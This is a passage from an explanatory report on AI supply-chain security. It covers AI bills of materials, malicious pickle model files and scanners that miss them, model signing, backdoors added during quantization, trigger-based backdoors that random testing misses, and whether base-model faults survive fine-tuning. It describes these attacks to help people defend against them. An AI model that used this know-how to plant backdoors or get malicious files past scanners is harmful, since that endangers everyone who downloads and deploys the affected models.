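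The Trustable AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM) is a British effort by a working group of the trade association Techworks. Friedman and Leiserson mention it among several technical discussions under way, alongside the work on CycloneDX and SPDX.

### A shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson think the formats have developed faster than agreement on what suppliers should record in them. They propose starting with a shorter list of fields, which they choose using three tests. The information must be fairly easy for suppliers to get, useful for dealing with supply-chain risks, and possible for different suppliers to record consistently.

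The main list has nine model fields: name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documentation. The integrity reference is a hash or equivalent. The supplier is whoever provided the model and the origin is whoever made it, which differ when a company downloads a model from someone other than its maker. The proposal describes a tenth field, for the model's role (such as base model, fine-tune or adapter), as possibly useful later but too immature to require broadly.

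This format gives lineage its own field, instead of including it in a description that also covers half a dozen other subjects. Friedman and Leiserson call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks, but they expect suppliers to have trouble stating it precisely after a merge or extensive retraining.

There is no field for known failures. The closest is the supporting documentation field, which points to model cards, evaluation reports and safety analyses that programs may not be able to read. Leaving failures out keeps the list stable, because a release's components stay the same while people keep finding faults in it for years.

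One of Friedman and Leiserson's two main complaints about the G7 list is that its elements are optional. They contrast it with the first minimum elements for software, which the NTIA, an American agency, published in 2021 as a baseline for everyone, and argue that a list described as "not mandatory" can hardly set a minimum.

This complaint seems overstated. The 2026 update of the NTIA's list does not create requirements either, and the G7 group does suggest that every bill of materials for AI include the elements on its list. A buyer could write either list into a contract. Even Friedman and Leiserson's own model legislation initially tells officials only to consider 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models, when they draw up a list.

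They also complain, more convincingly, that some elements are too vague, and single out "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as open-ended. One supplier could enter "input filter" under security controls and another could enter a 40-page manual. Both would have followed the G7 guidance, but a customer's software could not compare the two entries. Friedman made the same point when the list came out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, he liked much of it but found many of the clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations.

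They also object that the agencies wrote the list without the broad participation that shaped the 2021 list. Friedman led the American government's work on SBOMs for years, so he is partly comparing the G7's method with his own. Still, the vagueness he criticizes is evident in the text, and suppliers who had to fill in the entries would probably have noticed it.

The shorter list should be enough for a buyer who wants to find out which products contain a given base model, and it would be easier to fill in consistently. The G7 list is better for a buyer who wants to know what is wrong with the model, because it at least prompts the supplier to write that down, though only a person can use the answer.

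### A record for an invented classifier

Suppose a company called Fernley Health sells hospitals a classifier that reads radiology reports and identifies patients who need a follow-up scan. Fernley made it by fine-tuning Orrin-8B, an open-weight model from another developer, and gives each hospital a copy of the finished weights. The companies and models are invented. A short record, using entries from the G7 list and CycloneDX, might look like this.

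| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | FollowUp-Rad 2.1 | Supplier's word |
| Signature on the record | Fernley Health | Machine-checkable |
| Hash of the weights file | SHA-256, 9f3c…07a1 | Machine-checkable |
| Licence | Commercial, hospital use only | Supplier's word |
| Ancestor | Orrin-8B, commit 41d7e02 | Supplier's word |
| Ancestor's training data | None given | Unknown |
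| Fine-tuning data | 18,000 reports from two hospitals | Supplier's word |
| Test result | Found 141 of 150 patients who needed a scan | Supplier's word |
| Known limitation | "Less reliable on reports that compare several earlier scans" | Supplier's word |
| Vulnerability link | Fernley's security page | Supplier's word |
| Ancestor's known failures | None given | Unknown |

A hospital's software can fully check only two of the 11 entries. It can compute the hash of its copy of the weights and compare it with the one in the record, and it can use Fernley's public key to confirm that Fernley signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. Neither check shows whether the classifier works or whether Fernley told the truth.

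Programs can do a little more with some of the other entries. A program could confirm that commit 41d7e02 of Orrin-8B exists, but not that Fernley started from it. It could also confirm that the security page opens, but not that the page mentions every fault Fernley knows about. The hospital could test the classifier on its own reports, but it could not repeat Fernley's test without the same 150 patients.

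Fernley lists the training data of Orrin-8B as "unknown" because it has no information about the data. Orrin's developer does have that information, so under CISA's rule it would have to enter "withheld" in its own record. A hospital with both records would know to ask Orrin's developer.

Six months later, another company discovers that Orrin-8B at commit 41d7e02 often misses the word "no" at the end of a line. If "no" ends one line and "new lesion" begins the next, the model may read this as a new lesion. The company publishes the fault with the affected commit and 20 short test reports. The hospital's software searches its records for that commit, finds FollowUp-Rad 2.1 and alerts the radiology department. The department runs FollowUp-Rad 2.1 on the 20 reports to see whether the fault remains after Fernley's fine-tuning.

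The search depended on an entry that the hospital had to take on trust. If Fernley had written just "Orrin-8B", as the CycloneDX guide does with Llama, the hospital could not have told whether it had the affected version and would have had to run the tests to be safe. If Fernley had left the ancestor out, the search would have found nothing, and the radiology department would have wrongly concluded that the product was not affected. CISA wants readers of an SBOM to be able to draw that conclusion when the faulty component is not listed.

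How the other company describes the fault matters just as much. If it had written only that Orrin-8B "may misread irregularly formatted text", the software could still have matched the commit and raised the alert, but the radiologists would have had to guess what to test, and few would have thought of line breaks.

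## The case for securing model files and their origin first

In the invented record for FollowUp-Rad, a hospital's software could fully check only the hash of the weights and the signature on the record. Some security engineers would start with checks of this kind, because a program can establish whether a file is the one its publisher released, who that publisher is, and often whether loading the file will run hidden code. They would leave lists of failures for later, because finding out whether a model misreads decimal commas, for example, takes people, test cases and some agreement about what counts as a failure.

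The engineers also have reason to hurry because attackers are already uploading malicious models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models on Hugging Face that stole passwords and other credentials or gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. One study it cites found that the rate of malicious uploads had risen fivefold in a year.

### Files that run code when loaded

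Developers save a trained model to a file, and Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in method for this called *pickle*. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python follows when someone loads the file. Because saved objects can be complicated, the instructions may call almost any Python function. Normally these functions rebuild the model's tables of weights, but an attacker can include one that runs commands on the user's computer.

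The commands run while the model is loading, before it has processed any input. Someone who downloads a model to test its behaviour therefore runs the hidden code before the test begins. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but pickle is convenient, and PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, relies on it.

Hugging Face released a safer format, *safetensors*, in 2022. A safetensors file holds the values of the weights and no instructions, so loading it takes only a few simple operations. Independent auditors have examined the format. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, also restricts a file to fixed kinds of data. Changing the format doesn't change the weights, so a model that misreads doses will still misread them after it is converted from pickle to safetensors.

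Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, counting a repository as popular if it had at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers seem to have largely stopped using pickle for new models, while many older pickle files remain in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

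Even when a model's weights are in a safe format, other files in its repository can carry malicious code. Some publishers include their own Python code for loading a model with an unusual design, and a user who agrees to run it is trusting the publisher much as a user of pickle does. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). Publishers who convert a model to safetensors also often keep the old pickle file beside the new one.

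### What loaders and scanners catch and miss

Since November 2024, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off so that their users' models will load.

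A *scanner* checks a file for calls to suspicious functions without loading it. Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows the results to users. Of 8,859 files with a valid result in Qin and colleagues' study, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attackers can also use.

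Qin and colleagues then ran three existing scanners on 706 harmless files and nine example attacks. Hugging Face uses one of these scanners, PickleScan.

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

All three failed to scan seven of the attacks, in which the pickle data was packaged in a way that PyTorch or another library could open but the scanners could not. ModelScan did scan the other two but passed them as harmless.

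DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, works out what steps a file would take without carrying them out, then uses a language model to check whether they fit the normal loading of a model. In a larger test with 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. If the 9,544 pickle files in the study of new repositories were nearly all harmless, then at their measured rates DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms and PickleScan roughly 2,400, which is more than most people would look into. But Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves, partly from known attacks, and someone who studied DITTO might find a way around it.

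Even an accurate warning can go unheeded, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines publicly flagged models that developers still use.

### How a publisher signs a model

Signing lets users check who made a file and whether someone has changed it since, which a scanner doesn't. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that can be summarized in four steps.

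1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into pieces for the model.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
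4. After downloading the model, a user checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher, hashes each file again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the developer of an invented model, Orrin-8B, releases it with a file, greeting.txt, that contains only the word "hello". Someone who runs a copy of the download site changes the "h" to "H", which alters one byte.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
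|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 6b1e07c4…5af3d920 | 6b1e07c4…5af3d920 | Match |
| greeting.txt | 2cf24dba…938b9824 | 185f8db3…26381969 | Mismatch |

The hash of the weights is invented, but the two for greeting.txt are the real SHA-256 hashes of "hello" and "Hello". They look nothing alike, and changing a single byte in 16 gigabytes of weights would change the hash just as completely.

The intruder could also put the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder signed the altered manifest with a different key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong person. Users of the OMS software who check a Sigstore signature therefore have to state whose signature they expect, because accepting any valid signature would give them very little protection.

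Many publishers don't want to look after a private key for years. With Sigstore, a free signing service for software, a publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one with Google or Microsoft, and gets a certificate that expires after about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which people can only add entries. Publishers who watch the log can notice if somebody else signs in their name.

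Signing takes little time for most models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues timed it in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), using a powerful machine with 240 gigabytes of memory. Hashing a model with seven or eight billion parameters took about a second, and signing the result added roughly half a second. Llama 3.1 405B took about 32 minutes because its files were far too large to fit in memory. Checking a signature took about six milliseconds on top of the hashing.

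If publishers sign only the weights, an attacker can change the templates that format a user's request or the model's accompanying settings, and the signature will still pass. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack of this type and reports that signing the entire release, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack. An OMS manifest can cover the entire release if the publisher chooses to include every file.

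### Why models resemble software packages

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that open models have much the same supply-chain problem as software packages. They roughly equate training data with some of a program's dependencies, training code with its source code, training with compiling, and the finished model with the package users download. Someone can interfere at each of these points or on the hub where the model is stored.

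Proponents of securing model files first give examples from several points in the supply chain. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which attackers could have used to upload models under other people's names. Some accounts on the hub maintain hundreds of models. People have also published models under names that resemble those of well-known organisations. Model cards don't protect users from any of this, because a dishonest publisher can write anything in them.

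Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technology can prevent such attacks altogether, so they want to make them easier to detect. They take their example from the web, where a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which issued website certificates, led to public logs of all such certificates. The logs let a website's owner find a false certificate and complain, though they don't stop anyone from issuing one.

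They also consider the objections that other problems with open models are more urgent, that the tools are changing too fast and that any solution would cost too much. They answer the cost objection quite well for signing, using their measurements. They suggest that hubs should add signatures when publishers upload models, so that individual tools would not have to change. They answer the urgency objection less well, because their examples show that attackers can tamper with models and sometimes do, but not that tampering harms more users than ordinary mistakes in the weights.

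### Copies and training runs that a signature does not cover

A signature would not have exposed Thompson's backdoor, because the publisher of the login program would have signed it in good faith. Signing models has the same limit, and Google (2025) argued for it on the assumption that nobody had compromised the computers used for training.

*Build provenance* is meant to help with this problem. The system that produces a file signs a statement of what it used, such as the code, data and software versions. SLSA, a set of software industry guidelines, grades how far users can rely on these statements. Maruseac (2025), who leads the model-signing project, wants to combine signatures, model cards, SLSA statements and AI bills of materials so that a company can look up which of its models were trained on a poisoned dataset. If such statements had existed for PLIP, they could have replaced much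 of the 60-hour search.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers also publish a short cryptographic commitment to the complete list of training items. A developer could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't on the list without revealing the others. PLIP's developers could have used this to show that a known illegal image was not on their list. This would not prove that they had trained the model on that list and nothing else. Methods exist for proving how a model was trained, but in 2025 none was practical for large models.

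Quantization causes a more immediate problem, because many people who run models on their own computers use a compressed copy made by someone other than the publisher. The publisher's signature covers only the original weights. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who adds a backdoor while compressing a model can sign the result just as easily. To show that the copy is faithful, another person has to compress the signed original in the same way and get an identical file.

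Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler and processor settings. For comparison, volunteers can reproduce bit for bit more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

The missing details seem fairly easy to supply. Liu and Tsai tried to remake the compressed files in four Qwen repositories. Using only what the publishers had disclosed, they reproduced none of the files in the common 4-bit format they tested. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor. With another compiler setting, every machine they tested produced the same file, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could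 adopt that setting and record the other missing details.

### Adoption by model hubs

In September 2024, a participant at an industry meeting said that verifying whether a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem (*S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, 2025). Tools for this now exist. OpenSSF published the OMS specification in June 2025, and NVIDIA uses it to sign each version of its own models in NGC, the company's catalogue.

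Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the prototype signed each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity and showed other users whether the signature was valid. This is convenient, but users have to trust Kaggle to identify the uploader correctly. Someone with a stolen login might also get a valid signature, and the real owner would have to notice that signature in the public log.

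The case study does not list Hugging Face among the hubs that have adopted OMS. Hugging Face has its own option for signing changes to a repository, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 2% of models used it. PyPI, the Python package collection, withdrew a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Sigstore reports that PyPI adopted signed statements through its system in November 2024, and that Maven Central, the main collection of Java packages, followed in January 2025.

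Users also have to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models but that operators still had to set up checks on downloads by hand. Red Hat supplies a tool that can check a model before a server starts using it, but an operator has to switch it on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder gained access to some internal datasets and credentials in July 2026, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The break-in still showed that users who cannot independently check a file depend heavily on one hub's security.

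### What governments advise

In October 2025, Australia's cybersecurity agency issued guidance on AI supply chains that includes most of these measures. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it in issuing an expanded edition in March 2026. The agencies advise organisations to use file formats that cannot run code wherever possible, because these formats rarely have significant drawbacks. They also recommend using hashes and signatures, and keeping a register of the model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved.

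The agencies add that a hash or signature checks a file only against its source, so it cannot detect changes made before publication. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March revisions, lists new advice on risk management, on testing outside data in isolation before using it, and on testing models to see whether they perform as expected. The guidance also recommends that organisations require AI bills of materials. It does not support delaying records or tests until publishers have secured every file. It is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether organisations follow it.

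### A signed model can still be defective

Meiklejohn and colleagues call signing a useful first step but accept that a signature alone doesn't show what a model does. The model that turns "2,5 mg" into 25 mg could come from a reputable company, in safetensors format, with a valid signature on every file. A model with a backdoor in its weights could too, if its publisher had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Customers of hosted models have no file to check.

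Supporters of signing can reply that nobody can rely on a list of failures without knowing which file it describes. Suppose somebody altered the hospital's copy of Orrin-8B in transit. The hospital runs the 20 test reports from the warning about commit 41d7e02, and the model passes. That result applies only to the altered copy, but if the hospital entered it in a shared record, readers would take it as evidence about the developer's version. They could not detect the mix-up from the model's name, and on some hubs a stranger can take over a name that its owner has given up.

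The reports also need protection, because a competitor could invent a failure or a supplier could publish a false "fault not found". *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tamper-proof records of information about models, and the OMS format reserves space for such information beside the list of hashes. A signature would not prove that a report is true, but it would show readers who made it. If the report turned out to be false, they could judge that person's other reports accordingly.

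This reply is a good argument for including a hash in every failure report, but a weaker one for delaying the reports. Anyone who finds a fault in an 8-billion-parameter open model can take a few seconds to hash the files they tested, without the publisher's help, and other users can compare that hash with their own copy's. The publisher's signature matters more when a company is deciding whether to download the model.

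## The case for testing each finished system

A hospital could know which model file it has, who published it and how the base model fails, and still not know whether its own product makes mistakes that matter. For example, the base model that turns "2,5 mg" into 25 mg would not make that error at a clinic whose doctors always write "2.5 mg". A company that fine-tuned the model on thousands of German prescriptions may have removed the fault. Another company might use the model unchanged, but with software that rejects any dose above the drug's safe maximum, which would catch most of the errors. The fault is most dangerous in a product that reads European prescriptions with the original model and no dose check.

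People who reason this way would rather pay for tests of all four products than for better documents about the base model, because a test of the finished product covers its use, added training and safeguards together.

### The argument from context of use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that people have to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question". In one of their examples, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

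The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and bias. They think it makes sense to study the models themselves when people rely too much on flawed models for medical or legal advice. A misread dose is much closer to that case than to phishing. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two.

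Safety engineers have long made a broader version of this argument. *When Openness Fails* (2025) summarises their view that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how its parts interact. For example, a car's brakes and self-driving software could each pass their own tests, yet the car could crash because the software assumes a shorter braking distance than the brakes can achieve.

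*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, treats a system as a model, an environment and a "harness", the control layer around the model. The same model can pose different risks in different harnesses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point, that prompts, search functions, tools and users' habits shape a model's behaviour so strongly that its safety properties "cannot be assessed independently of the surrounding system".

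These works make a good case that no document about a base model can establish whether a product is safe, but they don't argue against keeping such documents. Putting tests first is a further judgement about how to spend a limited budget, and it depends on what testing can find.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

Two models with the same ancestor and the same training data can still fail in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind as the training data, set aside for testing). Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the model's starting weights), determine which of these models a developer gets.

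D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, so a clinic with that camera could not have used the standard scores to choose the best copy.

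Their language experiment is closer to how developers reuse models today. They trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test. Their scores differed much more on *stress tests*, which probe particular weaknesses such as trouble with spelling errors, and the standard score predicted most of these results poorly. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that stress-test results are "statements about individual model checkpoints", where a checkpoint is one saved set of weights.

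This favours testing, because every fine-tune is a new checkpoint that nobody has tested. But the same experiment also gives some support to records. On many of the stress tests, fine-tunes of the same BERT copy tended to behave more alike than fine-tunes of different copies, so knowing which copy a model came from gave some information about how it would behave.

Later researchers have extended the idea to large language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examines how the seed used in fine-tuning changes a model's answers to individual cases, differences that overall scores can hide. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to prompts, the written instructions that developers give a model. For example, a developer may never instruct a travel-advice model to mention visas, but the model may mention them anyway.

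Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements for three tasks and tested prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But developers can't count on this after a model update. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because the models followed long lists of instructions less well.

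### Replacing the base model

Developers look for this kind of damage with *regression testing*, which means running the same tests before and after a change to find what has stopped working. They often need it because suppliers withdraw hosted models roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes one company's method. The developers then have to move every affected product to another model, but they can use the old model's output as a standard of acceptable quality.

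*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio moves its product to a new model. Its engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for any that fail, and repeat until every task passes. They then run regression tests on the product's current workload and add any new failures to the test set. The first migration took a couple of months, and this routine cut the time to a couple of weeks.

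Average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most to particular customers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) therefore measures the *negative flip rate*, the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If a company tests both models on 1,000 prescriptions from several hospitals, the rate is the number of prescriptions that only the old model got right, divided by 1,000.

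| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the negative flip rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Those 30 prescriptions could include 24 from one hospital that supplied 60 in all. If the old model read 54 of the 60 correctly and the new model fixes none of the other six, accuracy at that hospital falls from 90% to 50%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. Here that share is 30 out of 80, so the company could have avoided 37.5% of the new model's errors by keeping the old one.

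When a new version of a language model gets a question wrong that the old version got right, the difference may be chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to three OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the drop was unlikely to be chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, yet 6% of the questions became reliably worse. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither perfectly nor very poorly, so these percentages would probably be lower for easy everyday work.

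They also checked what a developer would learn from one answer per question. Across all the comparisons, this produced 175 negative flips. Only 87 of them were reliable regressions, and the single-answer test missed another 115.

One of their results is perhaps the best evidence for the argument from context. The move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points when grading required the exact format, but by only 0.04 points when grading ignored surface formatting. The upgrade could therefore break a product whose software needs an exact format, yet make almost no difference to people who read the answers themselves. The supplier could report both figures, but only the product's developer knows which applies to the product.

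Many developers seem to skip these tests. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 changes to open-source code that referred to moving off a withdrawn model. Among migrations from models that have been shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the developers' messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although 11% of the changes added a line of code for checking results, and some developers may have tested without mentioning it. Yasmin and colleagues found that just 12% of the projects they studied specified a model's version, and developers who don't specify one may not notice that there is a change to test.

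### How many tests a rare failure needs

Even careful testers have trouble with rare failures. Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind the rule, that seeing no adverse events doesn't make the risk zero, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

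Under this rule, any company can test for common failures, since about 300 clean trials exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. But Kaur also calculates that a perfect result on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, is weak evidence about rarer failures. It lowers the odds that a model fails once in 1,000 requests, rather than half as often, by only 23%.

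Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a product that handles 100,000 requests a day would fail about once a day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each answer, the trials take 2,500 hours of work, and the company has to repeat them whenever the model changes. Software can check some answers, but someone still has to supply the correct answers to compare them with.

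The trials must also be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can make a result look much more certain than it is. Similarly, 300,000 variations on 500 prescriptions are much weaker evidence than 300,000 different prescriptions.

Planted triggers are worse still, because the bound applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker can choose a different kind. Suppose a backdoor responds to one string of six letters. There are about 309 million such strings, so testing 300,000 different ones at random gives roughly a 0.1% chance of including the right one. Ordinary customers may never type it, so the product could pass millions of realistic tests and still fail whenever the attacker wants. A tester could easily try all 676 two-letter combinations,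 including the "cf" in Lohn's example, but would first need a reason to suspect a two-letter trigger.

### Where testers should look

A list of known failures can supply that reason. Suppose that one request in 600 contains a dose with a decimal comma, and that the model misreads 30% of these doses. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, and a tester who picks requests at random needs about 6,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A tester who has read about the fault can test doses with decimal commas directly, and nine are enough. The chance of the model reading all nine correctly is 0.7 to the power of nine, or 4%.

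Kaur argues that a test is more valuable the more differently faulty and sound systems respond to it. In one invented example, a test provokes bad behaviour from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If unsafe systems behave badly on 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts and safe ones on half as many, a single clean result on the test is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts.

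Advocates of testing therefore have to concede that testers need clues about what to look for. D'Amour and colleagues, who call for thorough tests of each application, accept that designing them is a major challenge and takes knowledge of the field. They also found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so a model that handles spelling errors well may still fail on negation. Testers can easily get ideas for tests from other companies' failures.

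Testing each finished system could also save time on repairs. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared 840 reports of difficulties with pretrained models to 7,533 other reports from the same 31 open-source projects. The model-related reports took significantly longer to resolve.

A record of a fault in a base model doesn't show whether a descendant has it, so even supporters of records have to accept the need to test each finished system. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that publishers list specific known failures, but its proposed template warns that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models. It calls for new evaluations after distillation, merging or further safety training.

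A test of the whole product can mislead people too. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticises evaluators for examining either base models or deployed applications and missing the components and interactions in between. The product with the dose check might pass every test while the model inside it still misreads doses. If the company entered "fault not found" in a shared record, a developer who reused the model without the check could wrongly believe it was free of the fault. The company should test the model with and without the check and report both results.

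## Do defects in a base model survive further training?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fault in the base model can persist, shrink or disappear. A warning about a base model is useful only if the model's faults often survive in the systems built on it. If fine-tuning usually removed them, most warnings would be false alarms, and developers would do better to spend their money on tests.

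### Why training can leave a fault untouched

Fine-tuning corrects errors. For each training example, a program compares the model's output with the right answer and changes each weight according to how much that weight contributed to the error, so a weight that had no effect on the output doesn't change.

Suppose a tiny model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and calculates its output as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The base version has the weights (1, 5), but the second weight should be 0, so the output is 5 too high whenever x₂ is 1. A developer fine-tunes the model for a task in which the right output is 2x₁, using data in which x₂ is always 0. If the training program minimises half the squared error, the gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest) is

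(output − right answer) × (x₁, x₂)

and the program subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, say one tenth.

In the first example x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 0, so the right answer is 6. The model outputs 3, and the gradient is −3 × (3, 0) = (−9, 0). The first weight rises from 1 to 1.9. If the program uses the same example again, the first weight rises to 1.99, and it soon settles at 2. The second part of the gradient is zero at every step, so the second weight stays at 5 however long training lasts. The finished model, with weights (2, 5), passes any test that resembles the new data, but for the input (3, 1) it outputs 11 instead of 6, repeating the base model's error of 5.

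The second weight does shrink if the new data sometimes includes the second input. For the input (0, 1), the right answer is 0 and the model outputs 5, so the weight falls to 4.5, and each further example reduces it by another tenth. After 38 such examples it is below 0.1. But if only one in 2,000 of a company's 20,000 training conversations contains the relevant input, one pass through the data includes just ten examples. The weight then falls only to about 1.7, so the fault is smaller but still present.

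Training on new data can also hide a fault without removing it. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0), the base model's weights are (1, 5), and both inputs are always 1 in the new data. The base model outputs 6 instead of 1, but these examples don't show which weight is wrong, so training lowers both equally until they add up to 1, giving (−1.5, 2.5). The model now fits all the new data but is still wrong on the input (0, 1), and it is also wrong on (1, 0), which it used to get right.

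*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version for linear models of this kind. Each correction to the weights is a multiple of a training example, so training can only move the weights in directions that the new examples cover. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 new examples, the weights keep exactly the base model's values in at least 9,000 independent directions.

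Language models are not linear, and each weight affects many kinds of output, so training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. Some training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which would slowly reduce the 5 in the example. But the example still suggests that the faults to worry about most are those the new training data never triggers.

### Tokens that a model never learned

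Under-trained tokens are a real defect that works much like the second weight. A *token* is a word or piece of text that a model treats as one unit. The model has a row of numbers, an *embedding*, for each token in its vocabulary, and it uses a row as input only when that token appears in the text. If a token in the vocabulary never appears in the training text, training never corrects its input row.

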